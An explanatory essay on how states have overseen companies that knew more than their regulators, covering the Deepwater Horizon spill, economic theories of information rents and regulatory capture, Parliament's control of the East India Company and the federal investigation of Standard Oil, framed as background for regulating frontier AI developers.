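# Historical precedents for states regulating companies more capable than their regulators

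## In what ways can a company be more capable than its regulator?

Regulators oversee companies that usually know their own business better than the regulators do. In some industries, the company also employs more specialists, pays them better, decides faster and operates in places the regulator cannot reach. The capability gap is the difference between what a company and its regulator can know, do and afford. The British Parliament faced this gap with the East India Company, a trading firm with its own army, and American and European governments have since faced it with Standard Oil, the large banks, Boeing, Volkswagen and the dominant technology platforms. This history is useful now because governments are deciding how to oversee frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

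A company can have far more technical expertise than its regulator, as in offshore drilling. On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, and the explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers. The federal regulator was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Department of the Interior. Staff of the presidential commission that investigated the disaster quoted a federal employee as asserting that BP and the wider industry had ten times the expertise MMS could bring to containing a deepwater leak, according to Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010). Nobody measured that ratio, but when senior Interior officials asked two inspectors what they would do if the government took over the containment effort, both said they would hire one of the major oil companies.

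### Where the gap lies

The gap people notice first is in knowledge. Bob Graham, co-chairman of the oil spill commission, said that regulators "were consistently outmatched" and that the Interior Department lacked the in-house expertise to enforce its rules (KUNC, *Oil Spill Commission Regulators Were Outmatched*, 2011). According to *MMS shortcomings changed government response to Macondo well spill* (Snow, 2010), the government brought in more specialists from other departments and from the oil industry itself once the limits of the agency's science became apparent. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* presents a formal model in which this gap is normal in complex fields. The firm knows what each policy would do, and the agency learns only by monitoring the firm.

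Much of this gap comes from differences in staff and money. The Interior Department struggled to attract the most talented people because oil companies paid higher salaries, and the commission recommended paying the department's safety staff enough to compete.

A company can also act faster than its regulator, even a well-funded one. Some of the regulator's slowness is deliberate, because notice periods and rights of appeal protect companies and the public from arbitrary orders. The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), cited an estimate that natural gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6 percent more than gas sold within a state because of the administrative costs and delays of federal review.

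A company that operates across jurisdictions can escape a regulator that has a law and is willing to enforce it. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over credit card late fees that she said broke California law. Citibank had put its card-issuing subsidiary in South Dakota, where the rules were more favorable, and federal law let a national bank charge interest under the law of the state where it was located. The case depended on whether late fees counted as "interest". During the litigation the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, Citibank's own federal regulator, proposed a rule that they did, and the Supreme Court deferred to the agency. Twenty-five states had sided with Smiley (Kwak 2014, *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*). Between countries, the threat of moving can be enough to deter regulation. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international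 law, attributes most states' reluctance to pass new AI laws partly to the fear of driving innovation elsewhere.

Companies' political influence comes from having more at stake in a policy than individual voters do. Stigler put the cost of American oil import quotas at $5 billion or more a year. Spread across the population, that was too little for most voters to study the policy, let alone organise against it. The refiners who held the quotas had strong reason to study the policy and organise to keep it. Stigler conjectured that more concentrated industries can spend more on such campaigns because fewer of their members can leave others to pay.

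The state can also depend on the company. MMS collected the government's revenue from offshore leases and royalties and also policed safety on the rigs. The commission concluded that this gave the agency a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", in a passage quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. The Department of the Interior's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report* records that the department moved revenue collection into a separate office after the spill. This removed the conflict from one agency, but the government as a whole still wanted the royalties, and during the spill it had also needed the industry's engineers.

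A company is rarely more capable than its regulator on all of these dimensions, and it may trail on some. In the Citibank case, California had enough lawyers but lacked jurisdiction.

### What the state keeps

The state, however, has what Stigler called its one basic resource, "the power to coerce", which even its mightiest citizens do not share. It can make law, compel evidence, refuse permission and, as a last resort, use force. A company cannot repeal a statute, though it can lobby against it or move to another jurisdiction.

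These powers differ in how much knowledge they require of the state. Forcing a company to hand over evidence gives the state some of the company's knowledge, provided officials know what to ask for and can understand what they receive. Refusing permission requires less, because the company then has to do the explaining. Stigler gives two examples of plain prohibitions that held back a whole class of competitors without deep expertise. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, created in 1938, had not let any new trunk airline start up by the time Stigler wrote. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound payload if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroads. Stigler cited these rules because they also protected established companies, which want to use the state's power to coerce for their own benefit.

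### What ignorance costs, and what can stand in for knowledge

Information asymmetry means that the company knows facts about its costs, products or risks that the regulator does not. Suppose a government must buy a good from a single supplier whose unit cost is either 6 or 10, with equal odds, and only the supplier knows which. The supplier would refuse less than 10 if its cost were 10, so the government has to pay 10. It then overpays by 4 whenever the true cost is 6, an average of 2 per unit.

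Now let the government pay according to the cost the supplier reports, and audit the reports. Suppose an audit catches a false claim one time in four, and a supplier caught lying forfeits its gain of 4 and pays a fine. Three times in four the lie earns 4, so its expected gain is 3. The fine falls due one time in four, so it must be at least 12 to cancel that gain. If audits catch only one lie in twenty, the expected gain rises to 3.8 and the fine must be at least 76. In general, with a gain *g* and a chance *p* of catching the lie:

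fine ≥ *g* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

A large fine can therefore make up for a regulator's lack of knowledge, but the fine required rises steeply as detection gets worse. A fine of 76 is nineteen times what the lie was worth. The supplier may not have the money, a court may find the sum disproportionate, or a government that depends on the supplier may not dare to collect. Once the supplier expects any of these outcomes, the fine no longer deters it from lying.

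The economics behind the example dates largely from the 1980s. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) derives the best policy for a regulator who cannot see a monopolist's costs. The regulator bases prices and subsidies on the cost the firm reports, under terms that never force the firm into a loss or let it gain by lying. An efficient firm could profit by overstating its costs, so the regulator must let it earn at least as much by reporting them truthfully. Economists call the profit the firm keeps because it knows more than the regulator an information rent. *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) adds an audit. The regulator checks the firm when it reports high costs, and orders a refund if actual costs are lower than the report implied.

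Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole brought in a further difficulty, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014) sets out in its account of the work behind Tirole's Nobel prize. A company's costs depend partly on its luck and technology and partly on how hard its managers try, and the regulator sees only the total. If the government reimburses every expense, the rent disappears, but so does any reason to economise, and a cost that could have been 6 drifts upward. If it pays a fixed price, the managers economise and an efficient company pockets the difference. Laffont and Tirole showed that the best scheme offers a menu of contracts. The company announces an expected cost and receives a lump sum plus a share *b* of any overrun:

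payment = lump sum + *b* × (actual cost − announced cost)

At *b* = 1 the government bears every overrun, and at *b* = 0, a fixed price, the company does. The most efficient company picks the fixed price, and less efficient ones pick contracts under which the government bears part of any overrun. The company's choice therefore reveals how efficient it is, which the regulator could not observe. The full menu is complicated, but William Rogerson later found that a menu of two contracts, one fixed-price and one reimbursing costs, secures at least three quarters of the achievable benefit under some simplifying assumptions.

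Some of this works less well when the regulator and the company deal with each other repeatedly. A company that reveals low costs this year can expect a tighter contract next year, so it has reason to hide them. This is known as the ratchet effect. A regulator may learn more from a company by promising not to act on what it learns for a few years, if the company believes the promise. All these models also assume that the company knows the truth about itself. When a product is poorly understood, the company shares some of the regulator's ignorance, as Howell (2024) points out about AI developers in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, and a fine cannot make a company disclose what it does not know.

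### When the regulator stops trying

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the companies it oversees, through material incentives or a shared outlook. It is different from the capability gap, and either problem can occur without the other. The remedies also differ, since hiring more engineers does little for an agency whose leaders do not want to use them.

Stigler gave the idea its standard economic form. He argued that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Companies supply politicians with votes and resources, and get back subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on rival products or fixed prices. His evidence was weaker than this claim required. He found that states where railroads ran shorter hauls, and so competed more directly with trucks, set stricter limits on truck weight, and he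 attributed this to the railroads' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that sparsely populated states have longer rail hauls and can also more safely allow heavy trucks, which could explain the pattern without any such influence. They add that within a decade or so the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, which Stigler's theory did not predict. Sam Peltzman, who turned Stigler's argument into a formal model, later defended a milder version, in which even rules that improve safety on balance can favour large companies, because small ones struggle with the fixed costs of compliance. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) cites the exit of many smaller American banks after the financial reforms of 2010 as an example.

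A wide knowledge gap makes material capture more tempting. In the supplier example, suppose an inspector discovers that the true cost is 6. The supplier would pay up to 4 per unit to keep that quiet, in cash or, more plausibly, in the prospect of a good job. Laffont and Tirole concluded in 1991 that the larger the information rent, the larger the bribe a company can afford, and the more a government must spend to keep its own agency honest.

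Through cultural capture, regulators can come to favour an industry's view without being bribed. Kwak describes three routes: they see the industry's people as members of their own group, defer to those with higher status, or move in the same social circles. Laboratory experiments support the psychology, as people treat members of their own group more generously even when the experimenter assigns the groups at random. In finance the two groups overlapped, and 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. Kwak also tells of a bank executive who in 2010 took a visitor to be from the new consumer protection bureau. The visitor, who worked for the bank's existing regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." Kwak concedes that cultural capture is almost impossible to prove in a given case, because an official's beliefs always have other possible explanations.

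Despite that difficulty, people allege capture after nearly every disaster, and they alleged it of MMS. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that an accuser should offer a testable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively to cause it. One letter often cited as evidence of capture does not meet this standard. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission, since the commission would satisfy the "popular clamor" for supervision and grow friendlier with age. Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter shows what Olney predicted but not whether it came true. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation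 would, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefit of regulation. They suspect that weak capture is common, and it is a reason to repair an agency rather than abolish it.

### How to judge the cases

Cases from different centuries can be compared by asking whether the state learned what it had not known, whether the company's conduct changed, how long this took, and what harm occurred meanwhile. The first two questions need separate answers because an agency can uncover everything without changing what the company does, and even a record fine can leave a company behaving as before. The last two guard against overrating successes that came late. By January 2011 the American government understood a good deal about what had gone wrong in the Gulf and had begun to reorganise its regulator, but 11 men had died, and the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore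 Drilling estimated the economic losses at tens of billions of dollars.

Outcomes alone can be misleading, because a sound policy sometimes precedes a disaster, as Kwak notes in discussing the financial crisis, and a negligent regulator can go a decade without one. Selection bias is a bigger problem. Carpenter and Moss criticise scholars who declared capture theory a success on the basis of select cases, and a list of regulators' famous victories deserves the same suspicion. A case usually becomes famous because something exploded or because a very large company was taken to court. Nobody writes a commission report when an inspector gets a faulty valve replaced in time, or when a company gets ahead of its regulator without anyone noticing. Famous cases are therefore good evidence of how a regulatory tool works or fails, but they are poor evidence of how often it does either.

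## How did Parliament gain control of the East India Company?

On 31 December 1600 Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants the sole English right to trade beyond the Cape of Good Hope. Her charter ran for fifteen years, and the Crown could end it on two years' notice if the trade did not look profitable to the realm. For most of the next century and a half the East India Company shipped spices, textiles and tea from a few coastal settlements, and ministers rarely had to think about what it did in Asia. Its army began as a small force of Indian soldiers that it raised at Madras around 1748 to defend the settlement against the French, according to *The Government of India* (Ilbert, 1922).

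The Company took control of Bengal between 1757 and 1765. Its troops beat the nawab, the province's ruler, at Plassey in 1757, and in 1764 they beat an alliance that included the Mughal emperor. The next year the emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The nawab remained responsible for criminal justice, although the Company now had the money and the soldiers. Bowen's *The Business of Empire* cites estimates that the new revenues would be £2 million to £4 million a year. By the early 1770s the Company had an army of about 30,000 men.

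Neither the government nor the Company's own directors knew what the Company's territories were worth. The shareholders voted the dividend up from 6 per cent to 10 and then 12½, over the directors' opposition. In 1767 Parliament capped the dividend and claimed £400,000 a year for the state, in return for letting the Company keep its territories for the time being. Ilbert points out that these bargains assumed huge profits that did not exist. Much of the wealth was going to the Company's employees in Bengal, who traded on their own account and took presents. A Commons committee later traced £5,940,987 in gifts from Indian princes and others between 1757 and 1766. The Company meanwhile ran up debts of more than £6 million. The directors in London, like the government, knew less than the people they were supposed to oversee, because their employees were several months' sail away and had good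 reason to keep quiet.

### Famine, bankruptcy and the first attempt at control

Famine struck Bengal in 1769–70. *The Corporation That Changed the World* (Robins, 2012) gives estimates of one to ten million deaths. Ilbert put the loss at more than a third of the population. The historian William Dalrymple puts it at perhaps a fifth in *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*, DT Next's reprint of his New York Times essay of August 2026. Robins and Dalrymple both partly blame the Company's negligence. Its directors kept declaring dividends of 12 and 12½ per cent.

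Parliament did not legislate on how the Company governed Bengal until the Company ran out of money. In July 1772 the directors admitted that they would be £1,293,000 short of the payments due over the next three months. In August their chairman and his deputy told the prime minister, Lord North, that only a public loan of at least £1 million could save the Company. North could not easily refuse, because a bank failure in June had set off a financial crisis across Europe and Company stock was a major support for British public credit. But the Company had no other lender to turn to, so North could set terms.

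That spring the Commons had already rejected the Company's bill to reform itself and appointed a select committee to investigate its affairs instead. In November it added a second committee, which met in secret and reported within weeks. On that committee's advice, Parliament stopped the directors from sending their own supervisors to India, on the grounds that the Company could not afford them. North left the directors in charge, although he told the House that the Crown would govern the territories better than "Directors incapable of governing", as UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* records.

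The loan, of £1.4 million at 4 per cent interest, came with conditions. The Company could pay no dividend above 6 per cent until it had repaid the money, and it had to send its accounts to the Treasury every six months. The loan gave Parliament leverage, but this weakened as the debt shrank, and the Company had repaid it all by 1778.

The Regulating Act of 1773 made Warren Hastings, already the Company's governor of Bengal, governor-general, gave him a council of four, and required the five to decide by majority vote. Madras and Bombay now needed the council's consent before making war or treaties, except in emergencies or on special orders from the Company. A new Supreme Court at Calcutta, whose judges the Crown appointed, would hear complaints against the Company's employees. The Act banned officials from taking presents, barred the most senior from private trade, and set high salaries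 to make up for the lost income (£25,000 a year for the governor-general). To keep ministers informed of the Company's business, the directors had to copy the parts of the governor-general's letters on revenue to the Treasury, and the parts on civil and military affairs to a secretary of state, within fourteen days of receiving them.

The council broke down quickly. Three of its four members came out from England and usually voted together against Hastings. By 1776 he was so dejected that he gave his agents in London conditional authority to resign for him. He withdrew it after one of his opponents died and left him with the casting vote. The council also fought the court, because the Act did not make clear which had the higher authority. When the sheriff's officers tried to serve a writ on a landholder at Cossijurah, the council sent Company soldiers to drive them off.

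Ministers could now read the letters from India, but the Act gave them no power to change the Company's replies. Parliament also could not easily remove Hastings, the Governor-General. In 1782 the Commons resolved that he should be recalled, but the Company's shareholders kept him in office in defiance of both the House and their own directors. *British Politics, Imperial Ideology, and East India Company Reform, 1773-1784* (Gilding, 2019) uses the attempts to remove him as a case study in how distance shaped the government of the Company.

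### Legislators who owned the stock

Charles James Fox, a leading minister in the coalition government of 1783, proposed to replace the Company's directors with seven commissioners named by Parliament, who would control every appointment in its service. His bill passed the Commons comfortably, but the Lords rejected it after George III made his disapproval known there. William Pitt the Younger then took office in Fox's place.

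Many of the MPs voting on these measures owned Company stock. Dalrymple puts the share at around 40 per cent of the Commons at the time of the 1772 crisis. Philips's *The East India Company 1784-1834* (1940) puts it at 60 to 100 members, or roughly 9 to 18 per cent of the House, for the half-century after 1784. The periods differ, so both may be right. Dalrymple also claims that about one MP in 20 sat on the Company's board, but this cannot be true of any single year, because a twentieth of the 558 MPs would have been 28 people and the board had 24 seats.

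These members did not vote as a bloc. Philips counted about 58 MPs with East India connections in November 1783. Some had made fortunes in India, and others were London shipowners and bankers. At least half supported Fox's bill, the most drastic yet put before the House. The Company's influence showed more in the terms of the law that Pitt eventually passed. Pitt had seen the uproar over appointments, so he left them with the directors, and he negotiated the text with them. After the general election of 1784, at least 36 of his supporters in the Commons came from the East India interests.

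Pitt let the Company keep its right to hand out jobs but gave ministers the right to decide policy. The draft bill let a new government board "superintend, direct and control" the civil and military government of India. The directors asked him to strike out "direct", because it seemed to let the board originate policy as well as check it. Henry Dundas, Pitt's chief adviser on India, marked the request "Inadmissible".

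### How the Board of Control worked

Pitt's India Act of 1784 created a Board of Control of six unpaid members, including the Chancellor of the Exchequer and a secretary of state. In practice one of them, the President, exercised its powers. The Board could see all the Company's papers, and no despatch on the government or revenues of India could leave London without its approval. If the directors did not produce a draft within fourteen days of a request, the Board could write the orders itself. Shareholders had protected Hastings by overturning the directors' decisions, but they could no longer overturn a decision that both the directors and the Board had approved.

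The Act gave the Board fourteen days to return each draft. Dundas, its first effective head, soon found this too short and added an informal stage, so that a typical reply to India went through these steps:

1. The directors heard the letter from India read aloud. The Company's Examiner of Indian Correspondence and his clerks then collected the relevant papers and drafted an answer.
2. The Company's chairman and deputy chairman checked the draft and sent it to the Board unofficially, as a "previous communication".
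3. The Board's clerks revised it for the President, who went over it in private with the two chairmen.
4. The Company turned the result into an official draft. The directors examined it and submitted it to the Board, which made any further changes in red ink.
5. The directors accepted the changes or argued against them in writing. If the Board insisted, they had to send the despatch as amended, and the Board could go to the Court of King's Bench to force them.

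The Board did this with very few people. In 1803 it had 23 clerks, while the Company had 200 at its headquarters; in 1833 the numbers were 31 and 291. Nine tenths of the Indian business that London handled began with the Company. From 1809 the Company recruited talented outsiders to write its despatches, among them James Mill, who had just published a history of British India, and the novelist Thomas Love Peacock, who sat a written examination for the post. Mill's son John Stuart joined at seventeen. Philips thought the Board's officials were no match for them and usually found the Company's arguments more convincing. The Board once warned the directors not to assume it had conceded a point when it left an argument unanswered.

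Between 1793 and 1830 the Company submitted 7,978 official drafts, and the Board altered only a small proportion. Official drafts were the fourth step, after the President and the chairmen had already argued over the text. Philips found that they often made important changes at that earlier meeting, and that the Board had no trouble clearing official drafts in a fortnight as a result. The Board would therefore have altered few official drafts whether it had already got its way or its 30 clerks were approving the work of the Company's 300 with little scrutiny. Telling these apart would require a count of changes to the previous communications.

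Open disputes are better evidence, and the Board won the largest one. In 1788 it sent four of the king's regiments to India and charged their cost to Indian revenues. The directors objected that an Act of 1781 exempted them from paying for troops they had not requested. Pitt responded with a new Act declaring that the Board had the power to charge them. To get it passed, he accepted a limit on the number of troops, and the directors had to submit annual accounts to Parliament. Although the Company could out-argue the Board in writing, it could not overcome Pitt's majority in the Commons.

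Some Presidents of the Board hardly used their powers. For urgent matters of war and diplomacy, the Board could send secret orders through a committee of three directors, whose only legal role was to pass them on. Lord Castlereagh often gave way to this committee, and twice in 1802 it made him reveal sealed orders he had hoped to send through it unread. George Tierney, President in 1806–07, left the secret business to the committee altogether. The Board also had a reason to stay on good terms with the directors, who as a courtesy gave it the same share of Indian appointments as the Company's chairman received. Philips's figures imply that such a share would have fetched at least £10,000 a year if sold. Even without bribery, there was a risk of regulatory capture because the Company was supplying the Board with jobs for friends.

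### Orders that arrived too late

Review on this scale was slow. The Company rarely took less than six months to prepare a previous communication, and the Board usually kept it for three or four more. Then the despatch had to sail to India. The correspondence grew from 4,688 pages in 1793 to 11,218 in 1812, and by 1807 London was two years behind with its replies.

The 1784 Act had declared that schemes of conquest in India were "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation". It forbade the governor-general to start a war without orders from London, unless an enemy had attacked or was preparing to attack the British or their allies. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, nonetheless conquered Mysore and annexed large territories, and Lord Hastings (no relation of Warren) completed the defeat of the Maratha states in 1818. Bowen describes opinion in London as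 firmly against further expansion throughout this period. By Dalrymple's figures, the Company's army had reached about 200,000 men by 1803, roughly twice the size of Britain's own. By 1833 the Company controlled 500,000 square miles and collected £22.7 million a year in tax from 93.7 million people.

This was a failure of control, but it is hard to call it a company outwitting its regulator. Ministers usually chose the governor-general, although the directors formally appointed him. Parliament had also given the office more power in 1786, when Lord Cornwallis refused to take it unless he could overrule his council. That ended the deadlock of Hastings's time, but it also meant that Wellesley's council could not block him by outvoting him. The directors and the Board both tried to restrain Wellesley, but he could start and finish a war before their objections reached him.

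In 1829 the Company's chairmen admitted in writing to the Board's President that, except on general policy and personal cases, instructions seldom reached India in time for anyone to act on them. They still thought it worthwhile for London to review decisions after they were made, because officials in India had to report what they did and could treat the verdict on one case as a rule for the next. This is a fair defence of reviewing taxes or courts, where similar cases recur, but London reviewed conquests after the Company had taken the territory, and seldom gave it back.

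Parliament could also punish people after the event. The 1784 Act set up a special court of judges, peers and MPs to try offences committed in India, but it seems never to have sat. Edmund Burke instead led the impeachment of Warren Hastings, who had come home in 1785. The trial opened before the House of Lords in February 1788, and the Lords acquitted him seven years later. When Hastings came to the Commons in 1813 to give evidence for the Company, the members stood out of respect. The trial may have publicised abuses in Bengal, but Wellesley began his conquests three years after it ended.

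### Charters with an end date

Parliament had more success with the Company's trading privileges, which it granted for a fixed term. The charter came up for renewal in 1793, 1813, 1833 and 1853. If Parliament did nothing, the privileges lapsed, so the Company's supporters in the Commons had to win a vote rather than just block one. Each expiry also gave Parliament a deadline for finishing an inquiry.

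Parliament gained little from renewing the Company's charter in 1793. War with France had just begun, and Henry Dundas introduced the bill himself. The Company kept its monopoly for another twenty years and in return promised the Exchequer £500,000 a year from any surplus, but there was never a surplus.

Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of the Indian trade when it renewed the charter in 1813. Wellesley's wars had put the Company back in financial trouble, and from 1808 a Commons committee spent four years investigating it. Napoleon had closed the ports of Europe to British merchants, who now demanded access to Asia. Dundas's son, Lord Melville, who was at the Board of Control, told the directors that ministers would not support a renewal unless the Company let private ships into the Indian trade. The directors replied that they could not govern India without the profits of their monopoly.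 They could not prove this, because their accounts mixed trade with taxation so thoroughly that nobody could be sure the trade made a profit. Parliament left the Company its monopoly of tea and of trade with China, and ordered it to keep separate accounts for trade and taxation in future.

By 1813, a powerful group of outsiders wanted the Company's privilege for themselves, and a long inquiry had prepared Parliament to act. The regulator was still run by the same family and had not become much more expert since 1793.

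In 1833 Parliament took away the Company's monopolies on tea and the China trade and told it to close its commercial business, but left it to govern India for another twenty years "in trust for His Majesty". Shareholders received a guaranteed dividend of 10½ per cent, or £630,000 a year, and Parliament could buy them out only at twice the face value of their stock, or £12 million. The 1833 Act also introduced some competition into the selection of the Company's civil servants, but the directors postponed this and then had it cancelled. In 1853 Parliament took away the directors' power of appointment, which Pitt had left alone and the Company had then protected for almost seventy years, and opened the civil service to general competition.

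### What control did for Indians

British merchants had a lobby at each charter renewal, but Indians had none to defend the protection they gained from the Supreme Court. Parliament created the court in 1773 to restrain the Company's employees, and for a few years it did. At Patna, an Indian plaintiff won heavy damages against officers of the provincial council over a case they had judged, and the defendants went to prison. The Company's government complained, and in 1781 Parliament barred the court from revenue matters, protected the Company's judicial officers from lawsuits over their decisions, and ordered the release of the Patna defendants once the council had given security for the damages. Parliament also required the court to respect Hindu and Muslim law in disputes over inheritance and contracts, but Indians had less legal protection against tax collectors than before.

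Indian taxpayers also paid for much of the system. From 1793 their taxes covered the salaries of the Board of Control, and after 1833 they covered the Company's guaranteed dividend. State supervision did not stop the Company's most profitable abuse in Asia, which was promoting the smuggling of Indian opium into China to pay for tea. China had banned opium imports, except for medicine, in 1729. When Chinese officials tried to stop the trade, Britain fought two wars over it.

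In 1857 much of northern India rose against the Company. The war killed hundreds of thousands of people, by Dalrymple's account, and in 1858 Parliament transferred the Company's remaining powers, its territories and its army to the Crown. The Company survived as a legal shell until 1874. The state did not have to learn a new business, because the Company had stopped trading two decades earlier, ministers already decided its policy, and a civil service was in place. The transfer did not necessarily change how British India was run. In the 1860s opium still supplied about a sixth of its revenue.

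### When did the Company lose its independence?

Historians have usually described Parliament as gaining control gradually, with each Act from 1773 to 1858 taking a little more power from the Company. Bains (2023), in *The Board of Control for India Affairs*, argues that 1784 was a "radical rupture" that ended Company rule, because ministers now redrafted the Company's correspondence and chose its most senior officials. The dispute of 1788 supports Bains's view that ministers had the final decision. Philips's evidence on daily business fits the gradual account better. After 1784 the Company still employed the experts, wrote the first drafts, appointed the staff and owned the trade, and it gave up these roles over the next seventy years.

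The date Parliament gained control affects the lessons people draw from the case today. Dalrymple compares the Company with today's large technology companies and concludes that states can master corporations if they have the courage. By his count, it took Parliament 85 years, from the Regulating Act to the Crown takeover. His essay omits the Board of Control and presents the impeachment of Hastings as the moment when the state first asserted its power. But ministers had been approving the Company's despatches for over three years by the time the trial opened, and the Company was already a branch of government when Parliament abolished it in 1858.

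The comparison holds in some places. Dalrymple's example of Elon Musk declining to extend Starlink satellite coverage near Crimea in 2022, which reportedly disrupted a Ukrainian naval operation, resembles the Company's directors deciding on war from an office in London. His account of how a company's solvency becomes a public concern fits 1772 well. The comparison is weak on leverage. Parliament got its first real hold on the Company because the Company needed a loan, and loosened its monopoly because the charter expired. Nvidia, which Dalrymple values at over $5 trillion, needs no rescue and has no charter that Congress must renew.

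Parliament was willing to act in 1773 and passed the Regulating Act by an enormous majority. The Act failed because it set the governing council in Bengal against the Supreme Court in Calcutta, and because it let ministers read the Company's letters from India but not change the directors' replies. Pitt's India Act gave ministers that power in 1784, fourteen years after the Bengal famine of 1770.

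## How did the US government learn enough to break up Standard Oil?

When Theodore Roosevelt became president in 1901, American legislators had been collecting sworn evidence about Standard Oil for almost thirty years. Like British ministers after 1773, they could find out what a company was doing but could not stop it. The federal government still lacked proof that the company's old methods continued and a law that clearly applied to them. It got both between 1903 and 1911, and its most useful evidence concerned what the railways charged to carry oil.

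John D. Rockefeller and his partners organised Standard Oil in 1870 to refine crude oil, chiefly into kerosene for lamps. Within a decade its share of the American petroleum industry rose from about 4 percent to 90 percent, according to Lamoreaux's *The Problem of Bigness* (2019). In 1872 the railways serving the oil region planned to favour a group of refiners called the South Improvement Company. Members would get rebates on their own freight and "drawbacks", which were payments on the oil their competitors shipped. If the public rate were $1.00 a barrel and the rebate and drawback were 25 cents each, a member would pay 75 cents to ship a barrel and collect 25 cents for each barrel an outsider shipped.

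Oil producers forced the railways to drop the scheme within months. But while it still looked likely to go ahead, Rockefeller got the other Cleveland refiners to sell to him at prices they thought too low. That made Standard a large enough customer to demand its own rebates, which it used to acquire most of the remaining independents. The price of refined oil fell from about 25 cents a gallon to less than 10 during the 1870s, so critics objected to Standard's treatment of competitors and its political influence, and seldom to its prices.

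Standard Oil could easily hide much of its business. Railways arranged rebates privately with shippers, so a rival who lost a sale could only guess at the size of the rebate. Standard's ownership was also obscure. *How Chief Justice White Hampered Development* (2019) recounts that in 1882 its owners put the shares of nearly forty companies under the control of nine trustees. This arrangement gave antitrust law its name. The companies operated in many states, and each state could supervise only the operations within its borders.

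### Thirty years of evidence

The journalist Ida Tarbell could write most of *The History of the Standard Oil Company* (1904) from public documents because governments had investigated the company repeatedly. She listed inquiries by Congress in 1872 and 1876, by Pennsylvania, New York and Ohio in 1879, and by Congress and New York again in 1888. A federal commission on industry later devoted hundreds of pages of its nineteen volumes of reports to Standard. The sworn testimony included railway contracts, the trust's agreements and long accounts from Rockefeller and his colleagues. Standard's officers also offered to help Tarbell, and she discussed nearly every important episode with them.

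Ohio came closest to acting on this knowledge. Its attorney general, David Watson, sued to cancel Standard's charter because state law did not let a corporation join such a trust. Mark Hanna, a Republican party boss, warned Watson in writing that the lawsuit would harm his career. Watson persisted and won in 1892, but the court only ordered the company to leave the trust. Standard dissolved the trust and regrouped in New Jersey, which had recently allowed holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies. Citibank later did much the same when it put its credit card business in South Dakota to use that state's friendlier law.

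At first, federal law was not much more useful. Congress had created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887 to stop railways from favouring some shippers over others. In 1889 the ICC took evidence on a complaint from independent refiners, and in 1892 it ordered the railways to make changes, but they did not obey. It repeated its orders in 1895, and the case was still in the courts some twelve years after the first ruling. The Sherman Act of 1890 made it a crime to monopolise interstate trade. But in 1895 the Supreme Court let the sugar trust keep four refineries that had given it 98 percent of the national market, because it held that manufacturing was not commerce. When Roosevelt took office, it was still unclear whether the Act covered mergers (Winerman, 2003, *The Origins of the FTC*). In 1904 the Court ruled, by five votes to four, that it did.

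### A bureau with subpoenas

According to Fishbein's *Records Management in the Bureau of Corporations*, Roosevelt concluded as governor of New York that large companies were efficient and desirable, but that publicity was needed to stop their unfair practices. At his urging, Congress created the Bureau of Corporations in February 1903 to provide that publicity.

According to the *Report of the Commissioner of Corporations* (1904), the head of the new Bureau of Corporations could investigate almost any corporation in interstate trade, summon witnesses, question them under oath and demand documents. If a company refused, he could ask a federal court to enforce the demand. He could not fine anyone or order a company to change its conduct. His findings went to the president, who decided how much to publish. Roosevelt told Congress in 1904 that the Bureau would work "by co-operation, not antagonism",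 as quoted by the legal news site JD Supra.

The Bureau was tiny compared with the companies it studied. It had one employee in its first month and 31 by the end of 1903, and its library held 22 works on economics. Its budget for the year to June 1905 was $156,220. It later found secret freight rates that were worth nearly five times that amount to Standard every year.

The Bureau of Corporations had people who understood railway paperwork. Lewis Dalby, clerk to the first Commissioner, James R. Garfield, had been an attorney for two railways. The man who ran the Bureau's files from 1905 had been a head file clerk at the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad and elsewhere. Fishbein credits Dalby's railway experience with shaping how the Bureau kept its records. That experience probably helped in the oil investigation too, because the secret rates were hidden in bills and price lists.

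### What Garfield found

The House of Representatives asked for an investigation of the oil industry in February 1905, and Garfield reported in May 1906. On 5 May newspapers printed his summary with Standard's reply. Both are on the same page as the Morning Oregonian's *Talks of Merger* (1906), a story about Portland's street railways.

Garfield described several ways railways gave Standard cheap transport, including "blind billing". A railway normally wrote the freight charge on the waybill, the document that travelled with the goods. For some Standard shipments it left the charge off, and its head office later sent Standard a summary bill at a secret rate. Even the railway's local agents often did not know the true price.

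Other discounts relied on a gap between state and federal law. Railways had to file their interstate rates with the ICC but did not have to publish rates for journeys within a single state. Standard controlled refineries in 20 states, so it could use these cheap local rates more than its rivals and combine them into longer routes. Some interstate rates were technically public but filed so that an ordinary shipper would never find them. In California, Garfield counted more than 80 violations of the published rates, worth about $200,000 a year to shippers, half of it to Standard.

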